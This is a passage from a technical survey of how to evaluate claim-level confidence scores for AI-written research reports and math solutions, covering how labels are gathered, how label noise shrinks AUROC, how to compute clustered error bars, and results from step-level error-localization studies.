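Someone reading a ten-page report, unlike a rater judging one sentence at a time, also has to keep track of dozens of hedges and work out which ones affect the conclusion. The PaperTrail study suggested that readers may become more cautious without using the text more carefully.

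### Rewriting the sycophancy paragraph

The scores from the previous section and the table of hedges are enough to rewrite the example. Claim 5 has an overall confidence of 0.74 once doubts about its premises are included. Claim 6, the recommendation, has no score yet. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the method is ready if claim 5 is true and no chance if it is false. Then claim 6 gets 0.74 × 0.70, or about 0.52.

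| Claim | Confidence | Original wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sycophancy fell from 31% to 12% on the test set | 0.95 | no hedge | no hedge |
| 2. Earlier studies found a reduction too | 0.80 | no hedge | "quite likely" |
| 3. The rate also fell in a second model family | 0.90 | no hedge | "very likely" |
| 4. The test set measures the general tendency | 0.85 | not stated | "very likely" |
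| 5. The method removes the tendency | 0.74 | "probably" | "quite likely" |
| 6. The method is ready for the next model | 0.52 | no hedge | "possible" |

The paragraph then becomes:

> Fine-tuning on 2,000 corrected examples cut the model's sycophancy rate from 31% to 12% on our test set. The rate very likely fell in a model from a second family too, and earlier studies quite likely also found a reduction. These results bear on sycophancy in general only if our test set measures it, which is very likely. Overall, the method quite likely removes the tendency rather than hiding it. The odds are only about even that the method is ready to use on the next model.

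The recommendation improved most: it was the firmest statement about the future and is now the weakest. The paragraph now also states its assumption about the test set, so a reader can question it. If we use the scores as a stand-in for internal confidence and count each hedge as the middle of its band, F rises from about 0.82 to 0.97. The original's 0.82 is fairly high for a paragraph that recommended a method without reservation despite roughly even odds.

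The new version is nearly twice as long (94 words instead of 50) and duller to read. "Very likely fell" is also an odd way to report a measurement. The reader can't tell whether the doubt is about a bug in the marking script, a small sample or a copying mistake, and each would need a different check. A short reason, such as "unless the marking script has a fault", would be more useful than the hedge, but only someone who knows what the doubt is about can give it.

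Adding the confidence scores in brackets would make the text more precise but could confuse readers, because a "95%" next to a fall from 31% to 12% looks like a statistical confidence level or another sycophancy rate. It seems better to express confidence in words in the paragraph and give the scores in a separate list of claims. That list can also include the conditional score of 0.9 for claim 5, for readers who have checked the premises themselves.

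A carefully hedged recommendation can also still be a poor one. When the method has an even chance of being ready, "It is possible that the method is ready" gives the person in charge of the next model very little to act on. A better recommendation would be to test the method on questions unlike the training examples, which would check claim 4 directly.

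## Testing the procedure on research text

The scores in the sycophancy example are made up, so we don't yet know whether readers should trust the "quite likely" in front of claim 5. Suppose a team has 40 AI-written research reports and a method that gives every claim a confidence score. The team wants to know whether about 90% of the claims scored 0.9 are right, and whether they are right more often than claims scored 0.6.

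### Choosing the claims and fixing the method

A simple random draw would probably contain many results and citations but few recommendations, and no unstated premises unless someone had written them out first. The team should therefore draw at random within each type. Taking 8 results, 6 citations, 3 unstated premises, 6 interpretations and 2 recommendations from each report gives 25 claims per report and 1,000 in total. To calculate any overall figure, the team then has to weight the types by how common they are in the reports.

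*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), a study of fact-checking for AI-written research reports, favoured important and risky claims when selecting what experts would check. This focuses expert time where errors matter most, but the resulting error rate applies to the selected claims, not to the reports as a whole.

Before anyone sees a label, the team should write down every choice that could change the scores, such as the splitting prompt, the wording of the confidence question, the number of samples and the bins for calibration. In the example with five invented write-ups, claim 5's score ranged from 0.37 to 0.79 depending on how the rule treated answers that didn't address the claim, so a team that chooses the rule after seeing the labels can largely determine its result.

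If the scores need rescaling, the team should fit the adjustment on extra reports that it doesn't use in the test. It shouldn't split a report between fitting and testing, because claims from one report often share errors. Replacing each score with the accuracy of its bin creates ties, so it can change the ranking. In *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, whose tasks have exact answers, this method reduced calibration error but also reduced AUROC.

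### Where the labels come from

No practical source of labels suits every claim in a research argument. The table compares five, using figures from DeepFact.

| Source | Claims it reaches | Cost | Accuracy or agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerunning code | results (1 and 3) | computing time, plus access to code and data | runs should match, apart from chance variation |
| Checking a citation | citations (2) | reading time, or $0.21 to $1.16 per claim for Huang and colleagues' automatic checker | the checker matched their labels on 76% to 83% of claims |
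| Formal proof | mathematical claims (none in the example) | translating claim and proof into a formal language | a program checks every step, but not whether the translation is faithful |
| Planted errors | any claim that an edit can make false | a model or person writes the edit and somebody confirms it | high for the planted errors, unknown for the untouched text |
| Expert verdicts | all types, including 4, 5 and 6 | about 25 minutes per claim in DeepFact | 61% correct alone, 91% after auditing AI fact-checkers |

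(The checker's figures are for GPT-4.1. They cover claims in research reports generally, not only citations.)

The team needs to set a tolerance before a rerun. If the sycophancy rate is really 12%, a rerun on 200 fresh questions can give anything from about 7% to 17% by chance, so a result of 15% wouldn't make claim 1 false. Rerunning the same code will reproduce any bug in the marking script, so for at least some results, somebody should write a new script from the description.

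Checking a citation establishes only whether the cited paper supports the claim. Huang and colleagues point out that the paper itself may be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked. For claim 2, a citation to one study that found a reduction would be accurate even if the literature as a whole didn't find one.

#### Expert verdicts

Experts judge interpretations less reliably than most evaluations assume. Huang and colleagues recruited PhD-level specialists who had published in the relevant field. Each specialist proposed six research questions, received an AI-written report on every one, and chose the three reports they felt surest about. The researchers hid claims with known answers among the rest and told the specialists that full pay depended on passing hidden tests.

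The specialists judged only 60.8% of the known-answer claims correctly. About four in five of those claims were false, so rejecting every claim would have scored about 80%. If any verdict other than "supported" counts as catching an error, then by these figures the specialists accepted between a quarter and a half of the planted errors.

The experts did much better as auditors. Huang and colleagues showed them the verdicts and evidence of three AI fact-checkers in turn, each stronger than the last, and the experts' accuracy rose to 90.9%. They replaced their own mistake with a correct AI verdict on 22.4% of the known-answer claims, while a wrong AI verdict misled them on only 2.8%.

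Labels made this way may still reflect the fact-checkers' blind spots. The last fact-checker ran on GPT-5, so the labels could share GPT-5's mistakes and make its confidence scores look more accurate than they are. Auditing would be safer if the auditing model and the model producing the scores came from different developers.

Building the benchmark took more than 400 expert-hours for 944 claims, or about 25 minutes each. At that rate, the team's 1,000 claims would take over 400 hours. It makes sense to use a quicker method to label results and citations, and to save the experts for premises, interpretations and recommendations.

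DeepFact doesn't show how often two experts would agree about a claim like number 5, because Huang and colleagues considered it impractical to have several experts check each report. Work by Javaji and colleagues suggests that agreement could be low. Their annotators' agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.66 on which passages were claims but only 0.30 on which were evidence. Two readers who rely on different evidence may well reach different verdicts on the same claim.

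The team should therefore have two experts judge at least a sample of the interpretations, without seeing the confidence scores or each other's verdicts, and publish how often the two agree. For recommendations, the best label may come months later, when someone tries the recommended method on the next model.

#### Planted errors

Planting an error avoids most of this work, because the evaluator only has to confirm that the edit made the claim false. Huang and colleagues based their edits on mistakes they had seen in AI-written reports, including invented references, reversed cause and effect, and missing qualifiers. In the sycophancy paragraph, replacing "on our test set" with "in every setting" would remove a qualifier.

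In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5 rewrite passages in recent machine-learning papers so that a key claim no longer held, then filtered out trivial edits. This produced 713 paper-error pairs. Even the best of five models located only 39.1% of the errors when allowed to name ten suspicious passages per paper.

Natural errors would be more realistic, but their labels have problems too. According to Xi and colleagues, authors who withdraw a paper often don't say what was wrong with it, and comments on PubPeer, a website where readers criticise published papers, can rest on misunderstandings. Another group went through such material by hand and collected 91 errors from 83 papers.

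Planted errors can make resampling look better at catching mistakes than it is. If the team resamples the model that wrote the report, the new answers will rarely contain an error that somebody else inserted, so the planted error gets a low score just because the model didn't write it. The model's own mistakes may recur in every sample and so score high. Planted errors are a fairer test of methods that judge a finished claim, such as asking another model about it, but even then the team should report results for planted and natural errors separately.

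### What wrong labels do to AUROC

Suppose a share a of the claims labelled correct are really wrong, and a share b of the claims labelled wrong are really correct. Suppose also that the labelling errors have nothing to do with the confidence score, so that mislabelled correct claims have the same spread of scores as other correct claims, and likewise for wrong ones. AUROC compares a random claim labelled correct with a random claim labelled wrong, and there are three possibilities:

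- Both labels are right, with probability (1 − a)(1 − b). The claim labelled correct then gets the higher score with probability A, the true AUROC.
- Both labels are wrong, with probability ab. The claim labelled correct then gets the higher score with probability 1 − A.
- One label is wrong, so the two claims are really of the same kind, and which one scores higher is a coin toss.

Adding these up gives

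observed AUROC = 0.5 + (A − 0.5)(1 − a − b)

Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015) proved an equivalent formula in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*. Labelling errors of this kind pull every method's score towards 0.5 by the same factor. The best method stays the same, but the gaps between methods become smaller and harder to detect.

The labelling system that Obeso and colleagues used to train their probes found 80.6% of planted errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of unchanged items. The calculation below is not from their paper and applies those rates to a perfect detector. The values of a and b also depend on how many claims are really wrong.

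| Share of claims really wrong | a | b | AUROC measured for a perfect detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.82 |
| 27% | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.79 |
| 10% | 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

The ceiling is at most about 0.82, whatever the share of wrong claims. The middle row uses the share of unsupported claims that Huang and colleagues found in their test reports after excluding the planted errors. When only 10% of claims are wrong, most of the claims labelled wrong are actually correct, so even a perfect detector gets a mediocre score.

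Yet Obeso and colleagues report AUROCs of about 0.90 on long answers. Either their labels are cleaner on natural text than on the rewritten passages, or the probe and the labeller make some of the same mistakes. The second is plausible because the probe was trained on labels from the same system. A probe that copied this labeller exactly would have a measured AUROC of 1.00 but a true AUROC of 0.82. Their comparison with a human is too small to show which explanation is right, since 84% agreement on 50 items has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. To find out, people would have to relabel a few hundred test items and recompute the AUROC.

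Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, showed the effect of shared errors on short answers. They tested eight confidence measures and found that the ranking changed when they changed only the way they marked answers right or wrong. Some marking rules penalised long answers, and so did some confidence measures, such as the product of token probabilities. Answer length predicted correctness about as well as real confidence measures under rules based on word overlap or similarity of meaning, but it ranked last when a language model did the marking.

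Model judges also agreed most closely with human annotators on 450 answers. But Santilli and colleagues warn against using the same model to judge answers and to provide the confidence estimates, because its errors could then inflate the result.

Wrong labels also distort calibration. Suppose a method assigns a confidence of 0.9 to each claim in a group, and 90% of the claims are correct. With the error rates above, the labeller would mark only 78% as correct, and the method would look overconfident by 12 percentage points.

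### How much information 1,000 claims contain

Claims from one report tend to be right or wrong together, as claims 1 and 3 might be if the marking script had a bug. If each report supplies m claims, and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two claims from the same report, then n claims carry about as much information about the average as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent claims. For 40 reports with 25 claims each and a correlation of 0.1, this gives 1,000/3.4, or about 294. If 80% of the claims are correct, the 95% margin of error is about 4.6 percentage points, not the 2.5 points that 1,000 independent claims would give.

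Labelling more claims from the same reports adds little. Labelling 100 per report, or 4,000 in total, would be worth only about 367 independent claims, while spreading the original 1,000 over 100 reports would be worth about 526. These figures assume a correlation of 0.1, but the team can estimate the real correlation from its own labels.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows that treating related questions as independent can greatly understate the standard error in ordinary benchmarks. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, the standard error tripled once he accounted for the grouping. On a test with each question translated into several languages, it nearly doubled.

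To get an interval for AUROC, the team can draw 40 reports at random from its 40, allowing repeats, and recompute AUROC using all the claims from each report drawn. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. To compare two methods, the team should compute AUROC for both on every draw and use the difference between them, since some reports will be harder than others for both methods. Miller recommends the same kind of paired comparison for models. *evalci* (2026), a free Python library, offers grouped and paired error bars for model evaluations.

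These margins are wide compared with the differences researchers often report. With 294 independent claims, a quarter of them wrong, an AUROC of 0.75 is uncertain by roughly 0.06 in either direction. An unpaired comparison of that size couldn't confirm that a method scoring 0.75 beats one scoring 0.72.

### Simple baselines

An AUROC of 0.70 sounds respectable until a word count scores 0.68. The team should therefore give the same claims to a few much cheaper predictors:

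- **Length.** A longer claim contains more that can be wrong.
- **Position.** Errors became more common towards the end of the biographies that Min and colleagues checked, and reports may show a similar pattern.
- **Topic.** The predictor gives every claim the average accuracy of its subject area in the extra reports.
- **Existing hedges.** Claims that the report qualifies with "may" or "probably" get a lower score than claims it states flatly.
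- **Another model's opinion.** A model from a different developer reads the claim and the evidence and estimates the probability that the claim is true.

The other model's opinion will probably be the hardest baseline to beat. In the tests by Vazhentsev and colleagues, asking GPT-4.1 worked much better than any probe on a small open model. The other baselines need almost no computing, and the team can use the extra reports to combine them into one prediction. If adding the confidence score doesn't improve that prediction, the score probably reflects little more than length, position, topic and hedging.

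Claim type should be treated the same way. Suppose 90% of results and 60% of interpretations are correct. A rule that gives every result 0.9 and every interpretation 0.6 will be well calibrated, and across both types it will rank correct claims above incorrect ones more often than chance, but it can't help a reader decide which interpretation to doubt.

### Reporting the results

The team should give ranking and calibration separately for each type of claim. It should also calculate AUROC twice, first over all the reports together and then using only pairs of claims from the same report.

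AUROC over all reports together can differ a lot from AUROC within each report. Suppose 9 of 10 claims are correct in one report and 5 of 10 in another. A method that gives every claim in the first report 0.9 and every claim in the second 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, and its AUROC over both reports together is 0.74. Within each report its AUROC is 0.5, because all the claims have the same score. This method could help an editor choose which report to check, but someone who has to check a single report needs a method with a high AUROC within reports.

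The Brier score for each type should appear next to the score a constant prediction would get, because mean entailment did no better than a constant prediction on Bouchard and colleagues' STEM and geography prompts.

The team has only 80 recommendations, so five calibration bins would hold about 16 each. If each claim in a bin has a 70% chance of being correct, the share that is correct will differ from 70% by about 9 percentage points on average. Even a perfectly calibrated method would therefore show a calibration error of around 0.09 by chance. Two or three bins are enough for a group of this size.

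The usual formula for a margin of error is also unreliable for small tests. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using it for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. If experts accepted all 20 recommendations in a test, the formula would give a margin of zero, although a method with a true error rate of 14% would produce that result about one time in twenty.

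## Results on mathematics and other tasks with exact answers

A worked solution to a mathematics problem resembles a research argument because each step relies on earlier ones, but it is much easier to mark. The final answer is right or wrong regardless of the reasoning, so an evaluator doesn't need experts or another model to judge it. For this reason, *Benchmarking Uncertainty Calibration in Large Language Model Long-Form Question Answering* (2026), which analyses 685,000 responses, uses questions from the natural sciences as a stand-in for other fields that demand reasoning. It takes its reference answers from multiple-choice and arithmetic questions.

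These tasks leave out much of what makes research hard to check. A step in a calculation either follows or doesn't, whereas claim 5 of the sycophancy paragraph had a probability of only 0.9 even if all its premises were true. Solving an equation also doesn't require deciding whether a test set measures a general tendency, weighing an earlier study against a new experiment, or judging how much evidence is enough to recommend a method. Good results on mathematics are therefore only weak evidence that a method will work on research arguments. Bad results are stronger evidence that it won't, because a method that can't find a wrong line of algebra probably won't find a weak interpretation either.

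An exact final answer also doesn't show which step went wrong. To label the steps, researchers need a judge, many fresh attempts, or a task in which every part of the answer has one correct value.

### Exact labels for every part of an answer

*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, introduces a benchmark called SALT. A program generates each problem together with its only correct answer. Each answer splits into small units, such as matrix entries, and a unit counts as correct only if it exactly matches the right value.

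| Task | What the model has to write | Problems | Units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication | the product of two matrices | 300 | 863 |
| Kronecker product | each entry of one matrix times each entry of another | 300 | 8,618 |
| Code | the output of a Python function | 148 | 1,934 |
| First-order logic | every truth value that follows from given formulas | 400 | 8,410 |
| DNA translation | the partner of each letter (A with T, C with G) | 300 | 28,972 |
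| Words collection | all words of one kind in a passage, in order | 300 | 6,000 |

SALT has practically no labelling errors, but most of its tasks aren't chains of reasoning. Each entry in a matrix product, for example, depends on the two matrices, not on earlier entries. The logic task comes closest to an argument. The answers are also short, though longer than one-word replies, at about 97 letters for DNA and three entries for a matrix product.

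The main tests covered 55 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. On average, 68% of the units they wrote were correct on the code task, 40% on logic and 38% on DNA. The DNA rule is trivial, but the model has to keep its place in a long string.

In the comparison of confidence measures, token probabilities did better than stated confidence at both ranking and calibration. The best measure for ranking was the sum of the log-probabilities of a unit's tokens. A sum gives longer units lower scores, so part of its success may come from long numbers being easier to get wrong. Several measures did about equally well on calibration, with Max Probability first by a tiny margin.

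Ranking was poor among single units from the same answer, where many models had an AUROC between 0.45 and 0.70. The low end of that range is no better than guessing. Across all answers, AUROC was clearly higher for whole lines, such as a row of a matrix, than for single units, while calibration changed much less. In a research report, token probabilities might similarly point to a doubtful paragraph without identifying the doubtful claim in it.

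#### Reasoning and confidence

Models that reason before answering got more units right, but their confidence was less useful for finding the remaining errors. The SALT paper compares pairs of otherwise similar models, with and without training to reason, and also tests the effect of telling a model to think step by step. In relative terms, reasoning raised the share of correct units by 78% and cut calibration error by 61%, but it lowered AUROC by 23%, which would take a score of 0.75 to about 0.58. The better calibration came from the higher accuracy, and reasoning had no significant effect on calibration beyond that.

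One possible explanation is that SALT scores only the final answer, where a model may be copying numbers from its earlier reasoning. If so, the scores should be taken where the model first derives a result. The same would apply to a research report written after pages of private reasoning.

#### How errors spread

Units were more likely to be wrong when earlier ones were. Once 15% of the preceding units were wrong, the next one was right only about half the time. Some of this effect may come from the scoring, which compares units by position. If a model skips one letter of DNA, all the later letters move up one place and most of them count as wrong.

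A controlled experiment gives better evidence. The researchers took DNA answers that models had written, replaced some of the letters and had each model write the next letter again. Making correct letters wrong lowered the chance of a correct next letter by about 23 percentage points on average, while correcting wrong ones raised it by about 12. Errors anywhere in the answer had a larger effect than errors in the last ten letters alone. Yet the correct letter at each position doesn't depend on the earlier letters in the answer, so the errors spread without any logical connection.

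This suggests that claims in a research argument may be wrong together even when a graph of premises and conclusions shows no link between them. The size of the effect may be different there, though, because a model probably uses the letters it has just written to find its place in the DNA string, and wrong letters would make that harder.

The findings also carry over better to some tasks with exact answers than to others. Confidence measures ranked in a similar order on SALT's lines and on AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, with rank correlations of 0.68 for AUROC and 0.74 for calibration error. Their order on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, agreed only weakly with their order on SALT.

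### Predicting that a solution will fail

Many published results on mathematics measure how well a method predicts whether the final answer will be right, which is easier than finding the wrong step. Claim-level confidence requires a score for each step, and a method can predict failure very well without providing one. For example, Miao and Ungar's probe predicted a model's accuracy from the end of the question, before the model had written any steps. It may have detected a hard question or a gap in the model's knowledge, but it can't have detected a mistake in the solution. On mathematics, the entity probes described earlier also gave each solution a single score.

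*Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues, 2026) measured uncertainty at every token of a solution and summarised the resulting curve with 30 numbers, such as the average near the start and the slope. A simple classifier used these numbers to predict whether the final answer was correct. Its AUROC was 0.73 to 0.81 for five small models on grade-school word problems, and 0.52 to 0.80 on logic puzzles. In the best case, the first 300 tokens were enough to reach 0.80, which could help a system abandon a failing attempt early. But the classifier makes only one prediction for the whole solution, so a reader who gets a warning still has to check every line.

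In *Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability*, Zhao (2026) had Qwen2.5 7B solve 300 of the same kind of word problem and turned the average log-probability of each step's tokens into a confidence score. Calibration error rose from 0.186 at the first step (step 0) to 0.312 at step 7. This rise does not show that the model became more overconfident about its steps as it went on, though it is easy to read it that way.

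But Zhao had no labels for the steps, so the calibration error compares each step's confidence with the correctness of the final answer. A correct first step counts as a failure if the model makes a mistake later. The confidence scores also hardly varied. At step 0 they all lay between 0.802 and 0.818, while the model solved 63% of the problems. The reported error of about 0.19 is the gap between those figures.

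Much the same explanation can account for the rise. Only solutions with at least eight steps have a step 7, and there were 42 or 25 of these, depending on which of Zhao's tables is right. If confidence stayed near 0.81, as Zhao says it roughly did, an error of 0.312 means about half of these long solutions were wrong. Longer problems are usually harder, so the same rise would appear even if confidence never changed during any solution.

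Zhao's main method is more useful. After each step, the model finishes the solution five times, and the entropy of the five final answers measures how much they disagree. Solutions in which disagreement never rose from one step to the next were correct 69% of the time, compared with 47% for the others. On 500 competition problems, the figures were 64% and 30%. A rise in disagreement might also mark the step where the solution went wrong, but testing that would require labels showing which steps are correct.

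The results on word problems call for some caution. The same model solved about 90% of the full test set but only 63% of the 300 problems drawn from it at random, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Voting among complete solutions also did slightly better than Zhao's method when both answered the same share of the 300 problems. With three solutions per problem, 71% of the answers kept by voting were correct, compared with 69% for Zhao's method.

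### Finding the wrong step

In *ReProbe*, Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to score each step. It takes the hidden states from every layer for each token in a step, processes them with a small network, averages the result over the step and outputs the probability that the step is correct. They trained it on about 32,000 solutions to mathematics problems. Either DeepSeek-R1 or the model that wrote the solutions labelled the steps, after being given the correct final answer to each problem.

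The probe was compared mainly with process reward models, separate language models trained to judge partial solutions. The larger ones have over 750 times as many parameters as the probe. The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve for detecting wrong steps in Qwen3 8B's solutions. Random guessing would score equal to the share of steps that are wrong, so the baseline differs between columns.

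| Method | Competition mathematics | Proofs | Trip planning | Science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| P(true) | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.57 | 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a process reward model | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| ReProbe, labels from the model itself | 0.56 | 0.26 | 0.80 | 0.55 |

The probe clearly beat the methods that need no training, and it carried over from mathematics to planning and science questions. Its weakest result was on proofs, which are more like arguments than the other tasks are and have no final number to check. The best process reward model reached only 0.33 on proofs.

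The labels for proofs may be part of the problem. DeepSeek-R1 also labelled the test steps, and it matched human labels on 95% of the steps in one mathematics set but only about 90% in a mixed sample of proofs, planning and general questions. It labelled about 15% of the proof steps as incorrect. If it mislabels one step in ten, those mistakes could account for a large part of that 15%.

The probe in the table was trained on the other model's labels, so it didn't succeed by copying DeepSeek-R1's tendencies. But the score pools steps from many problems, so it doesn't show that the method can find the bad step in a particular solution.

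#### A test within failed solutions

Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, tested this directly on hard mathematics problems with 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3. They restarted each failed solution from different points, usually eight or sixteen times per point, and counted how often the model still reached the right answer. They defined a solution as having a failing step if success was possible at first but became almost impossible from some step onwards.

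Here is an invented example with eight restarts from each point:

| Restart after step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 8 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Best success rate from here on | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0 | 0 |

The failing step is the first where the bottom row is 0.1 or less, which here is step 4. Step 2 has a zero but doesn't count, because the model later got back to a point from which it could succeed.

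Not every failure has such a step. In some, the model could not have solved the problem even from the start. In others, it could still have reached the right answer from a late point in the solution but gave a wrong one.

A probe on the hidden states predicted wrong final answers with an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. This was only slightly better than a classifier that used just eleven features of the text, such as how often the model backtracked, which scored 0.78 and 0.77. The probe was least useful where a failing step existed. With the larger model, it gave at least a 50% chance of being correct to 81% of the wrong solutions that had a failing step, but to only 47% of those the model could still have corrected. A model that has settled on a wrong path may show few signs of doubt at the end.

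The probes did worse at finding the failing step itself. Failing steps typically come 70% to 75% of the way through a solution, so Subhnil and colleagues compared their probes with a rule that always picks a step at a fixed fraction of the solution's length. A guess counted as correct if it was within two steps of the failing one. With the smaller model, a probe trained specifically to find the failing step didn't beat this rule in any of ten runs on 2,289 solutions. Averaging five such probes beat the rule under one of two training settings. With the larger model, the researchers tested only one kind of probe, and it did worse than the rule in all five runs.

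This doesn't prove that hidden states lack the information. For about half of the solutions, the hidden state stored for the last step came from an earlier step. The labels are also based on few restarts, which Subhnil and colleagues think is the more serious limit. The small success of the averaged probes suggests some signal beyond length.

A failing step in this sense also differs from a false claim. A model can make a sign error and correct it two steps later, or take a valid step that leads nowhere and never recover. ReProbe is meant to detect wrong steps, while this study looks for the point after which the model no longer recovers, so the two results don't contradict each other. Still, every method for finding errors should have to beat a length rule, and the published comparison for ReProbe doesn't include one.

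Restarting could in principle replace the probe, but it would take more computation and only works if somebody can recognise a correct final answer. For the sycophancy paragraph, nobody knows yet whether the method removes the tendency, so there is nothing to compare the restarts with.

#### Small changes to the input

*Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a weakness of token probabilities, which can be low just because the model had several good ways to continue. In one of its examples, a model tracks football players who swap positions. At the start of a sentence, the model gives "At" a probability of 0.25, "After" 0.22 and "Now" 0.17, and any of them would work. Later it writes that Claire is now "left" midfielder, giving "left" a probability of 0.77, although the correct word is "right".

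Their method makes tiny changes to the embeddings, which are the lists of numbers that represent the tokens when they enter the model. It then measures how far the probability of each written token falls:

s(xₜ) = log p(xₜ | original input) − log p(xₜ | changed input)

In the example, a small random change moved "At" from 0.252 to 0.248, so s is about 0.02. It moved "left" from 0.773 to 0.696, so s is about 0.10. The uncertain claim has the larger s even though its token had the higher probability. The stronger version of the method uses the change that most reduces the probability of the whole solution, and each sentence gets the highest score among its tokens.

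Wen and colleagues collected 300 faulty solutions per model for mathematics and another 300 for logic puzzles. GPT-5.6 marked the first wrong sentence in each, and human checkers agreed with its choice in 94% of the 180 cases they examined. The table shows how often the first wrong sentence was among the 20% with the most suspicious scores, given as a range across three small models. Picking 20% of the sentences at random would include the first wrong one about 20% of the time.

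| Method | Mathematics | Logic |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest token probability | 28–38% | 32–50% |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 34–50% | 40–54% |
| Graph of claims and fresh answers | 21–32% | 30–44% |
| Random changes to the input | 50–54% | 46–55% |
| Chosen changes to the input | 50–59% | 50–58% |

A reader who checks a fifth of the sentences would therefore find the first error about half the time. On harder science questions, with the newer models gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3.5 27B, the figures were 43% and 50%. These tests used only solutions known to contain an error, and none of the methods compared relied on a sentence's position alone.

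The graph method did poorly here, but Wen and colleagues found the opposite order on biographies, where the graph had an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.89 and changes to the input had only 0.58 to 0.68. In mathematics, resampling also flags the later steps that follow from the first mistake, so it can't easily locate that mistake. A ranking of methods based on encyclopedic facts may therefore be reversed for arguments.

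Better flags may also lead to better corrections. When GPT-5.6 inspected the most suspicious 10% of sentences and suggested changes, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on precalculus problems rose from 33% to 51%. When the sentences were chosen by token probability instead, accuracy rose to 43%. The test had only 100 questions, and GPT-5.6 is a far stronger model than Llama 3.1 8B.

### Correct steps that could easily have gone wrong

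A correct step can deserve a low score. Suppose the model in the football example had happened to write that Claire is now "right" midfielder. The step would have been correct, but the model gave that word a probability of only 0.22. Wen and colleagues call such steps fragile.

The researchers took solutions in which every step was correct but the model's repeated answers to the question agreed at most 70% of the time. They then had the model rewrite a flagged sentence ten times from the same starting point and counted how often it made an error. Among the 10% of sentences that the stronger version of their method flagged, the riskiest one in each solution went wrong in 19% to 31% of the rewrites, on average. For sentences flagged using token probabilities, the range was 10% to 22%. The method thus detects some real instability in the model, even where the text contains no error.

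Fragile steps complicate the tests in the previous section. If a premise is true but the model would have got it wrong three times in ten, a confidence of 0.7 describes the model's reliability well. But AUROC penalises that score whenever a wrong claim elsewhere gets 0.8. Calibration is fairer to such scores because it is measured over groups of claims instead of single pairs. It can't be applied directly to Wen and colleagues' scores, though, because they only rank the steps of one solution. The scores aren't probabilities and may not be comparable between solutions.

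## Results on research reports and AI-written papers

Unlike mathematics problems, research reports have no answer key. Developers of "deep research" agents, which search the web and write up what they find, have therefore mostly scored confidence in short answers rather than in whole reports. The agent breaks its topic into sub-questions, and the developers test its confidence on similar questions that they can mark. It is harder to find out whether the scores are still informative once the answers are part of a report.

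### Agents that search and write reports

In *Towards Trustworthy Report Generation*, Yuan, Wang and Lei (2026) built an agent in which a planner divides the topic into sections, a researcher answers search queries for each section, and a writer adds the introduction and conclusion. The researcher repeatedly thinks, searches and reads, and most of these steps end with a whole-number confidence score. Scores above 6 count as high and scores below 4 as low.

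The score comes from an extra model output that earlier work had trained along with the answers. According to Yuan and colleagues, it reflects how well the evidence gathered so far supports the current conclusion, not the probability that the final answer is right. In their worked example about the investor Duan Yongping, however, the score rises from 3 to 8 after the agent opens a page that gives it no new information, because the page's text is the same sentence that the search results had already displayed.

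The agent answered 61.6% of a set of hard multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 54.0% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the other models. On a set of search questions, its normalised calibration error was 0.34, barely better than Claude 4 Sonnet's 0.36. All the models in the comparison are now old. Yuan and colleagues say they measured calibration on the search questions because the answers are not always clearly right or wrong. But calibration error requires a mark for every answer, and they don't explain how they marked them.

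They also scored whole reports on 100 research tasks, where their agent got 34.1 and the best commercial one 48.9. Those scores cover qualities such as depth and readability, so they can't show whether the confidence numbers in a report are any good. The only evidence on that is a sample report about three investors, which has a number after most sentences:

| Section of the report | Confidence scores, in order |
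|---|---|
| Duan Yongping | 8, 8, 8, 6, 6, 8 |
| Warren Buffett | 5, 3, 3, 3, 5, 3 |
| Charlie Munger | 4, 4, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 |

The scores clearly distinguish one section from the others but distinguish much less between claims within a section. This could happen if a score mostly reflects how well the search for that section went. Yuan and colleagues describe Buffett's preference for companies with a lasting competitive advantage, such as Coca-Cola, as a typical high-confidence claim, but in the report that preference scores 5 and the Coca-Cola passage scores 3. The introduction and closing lines, which draw the report's material together, have no scores.

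This is only one sample, but if it is typical, an editor could use the scores to decide which section to check, but not which sentence. Yuan and colleagues also claim that their method significantly increases user trust, but none of their experiments measures trust, and more trust would be a benefit only if the scores were reliable.

#### Asking before and after the answer

Xu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *DualStake*, ask a search agent for its confidence twice. It gives "evidence confidence" after its last search, before it writes an answer, and "answer confidence" just after the answer. Both numbers are meant to predict whether the answer is correct. Despite its name, evidence confidence doesn't measure whether a particular source supports a particular claim.

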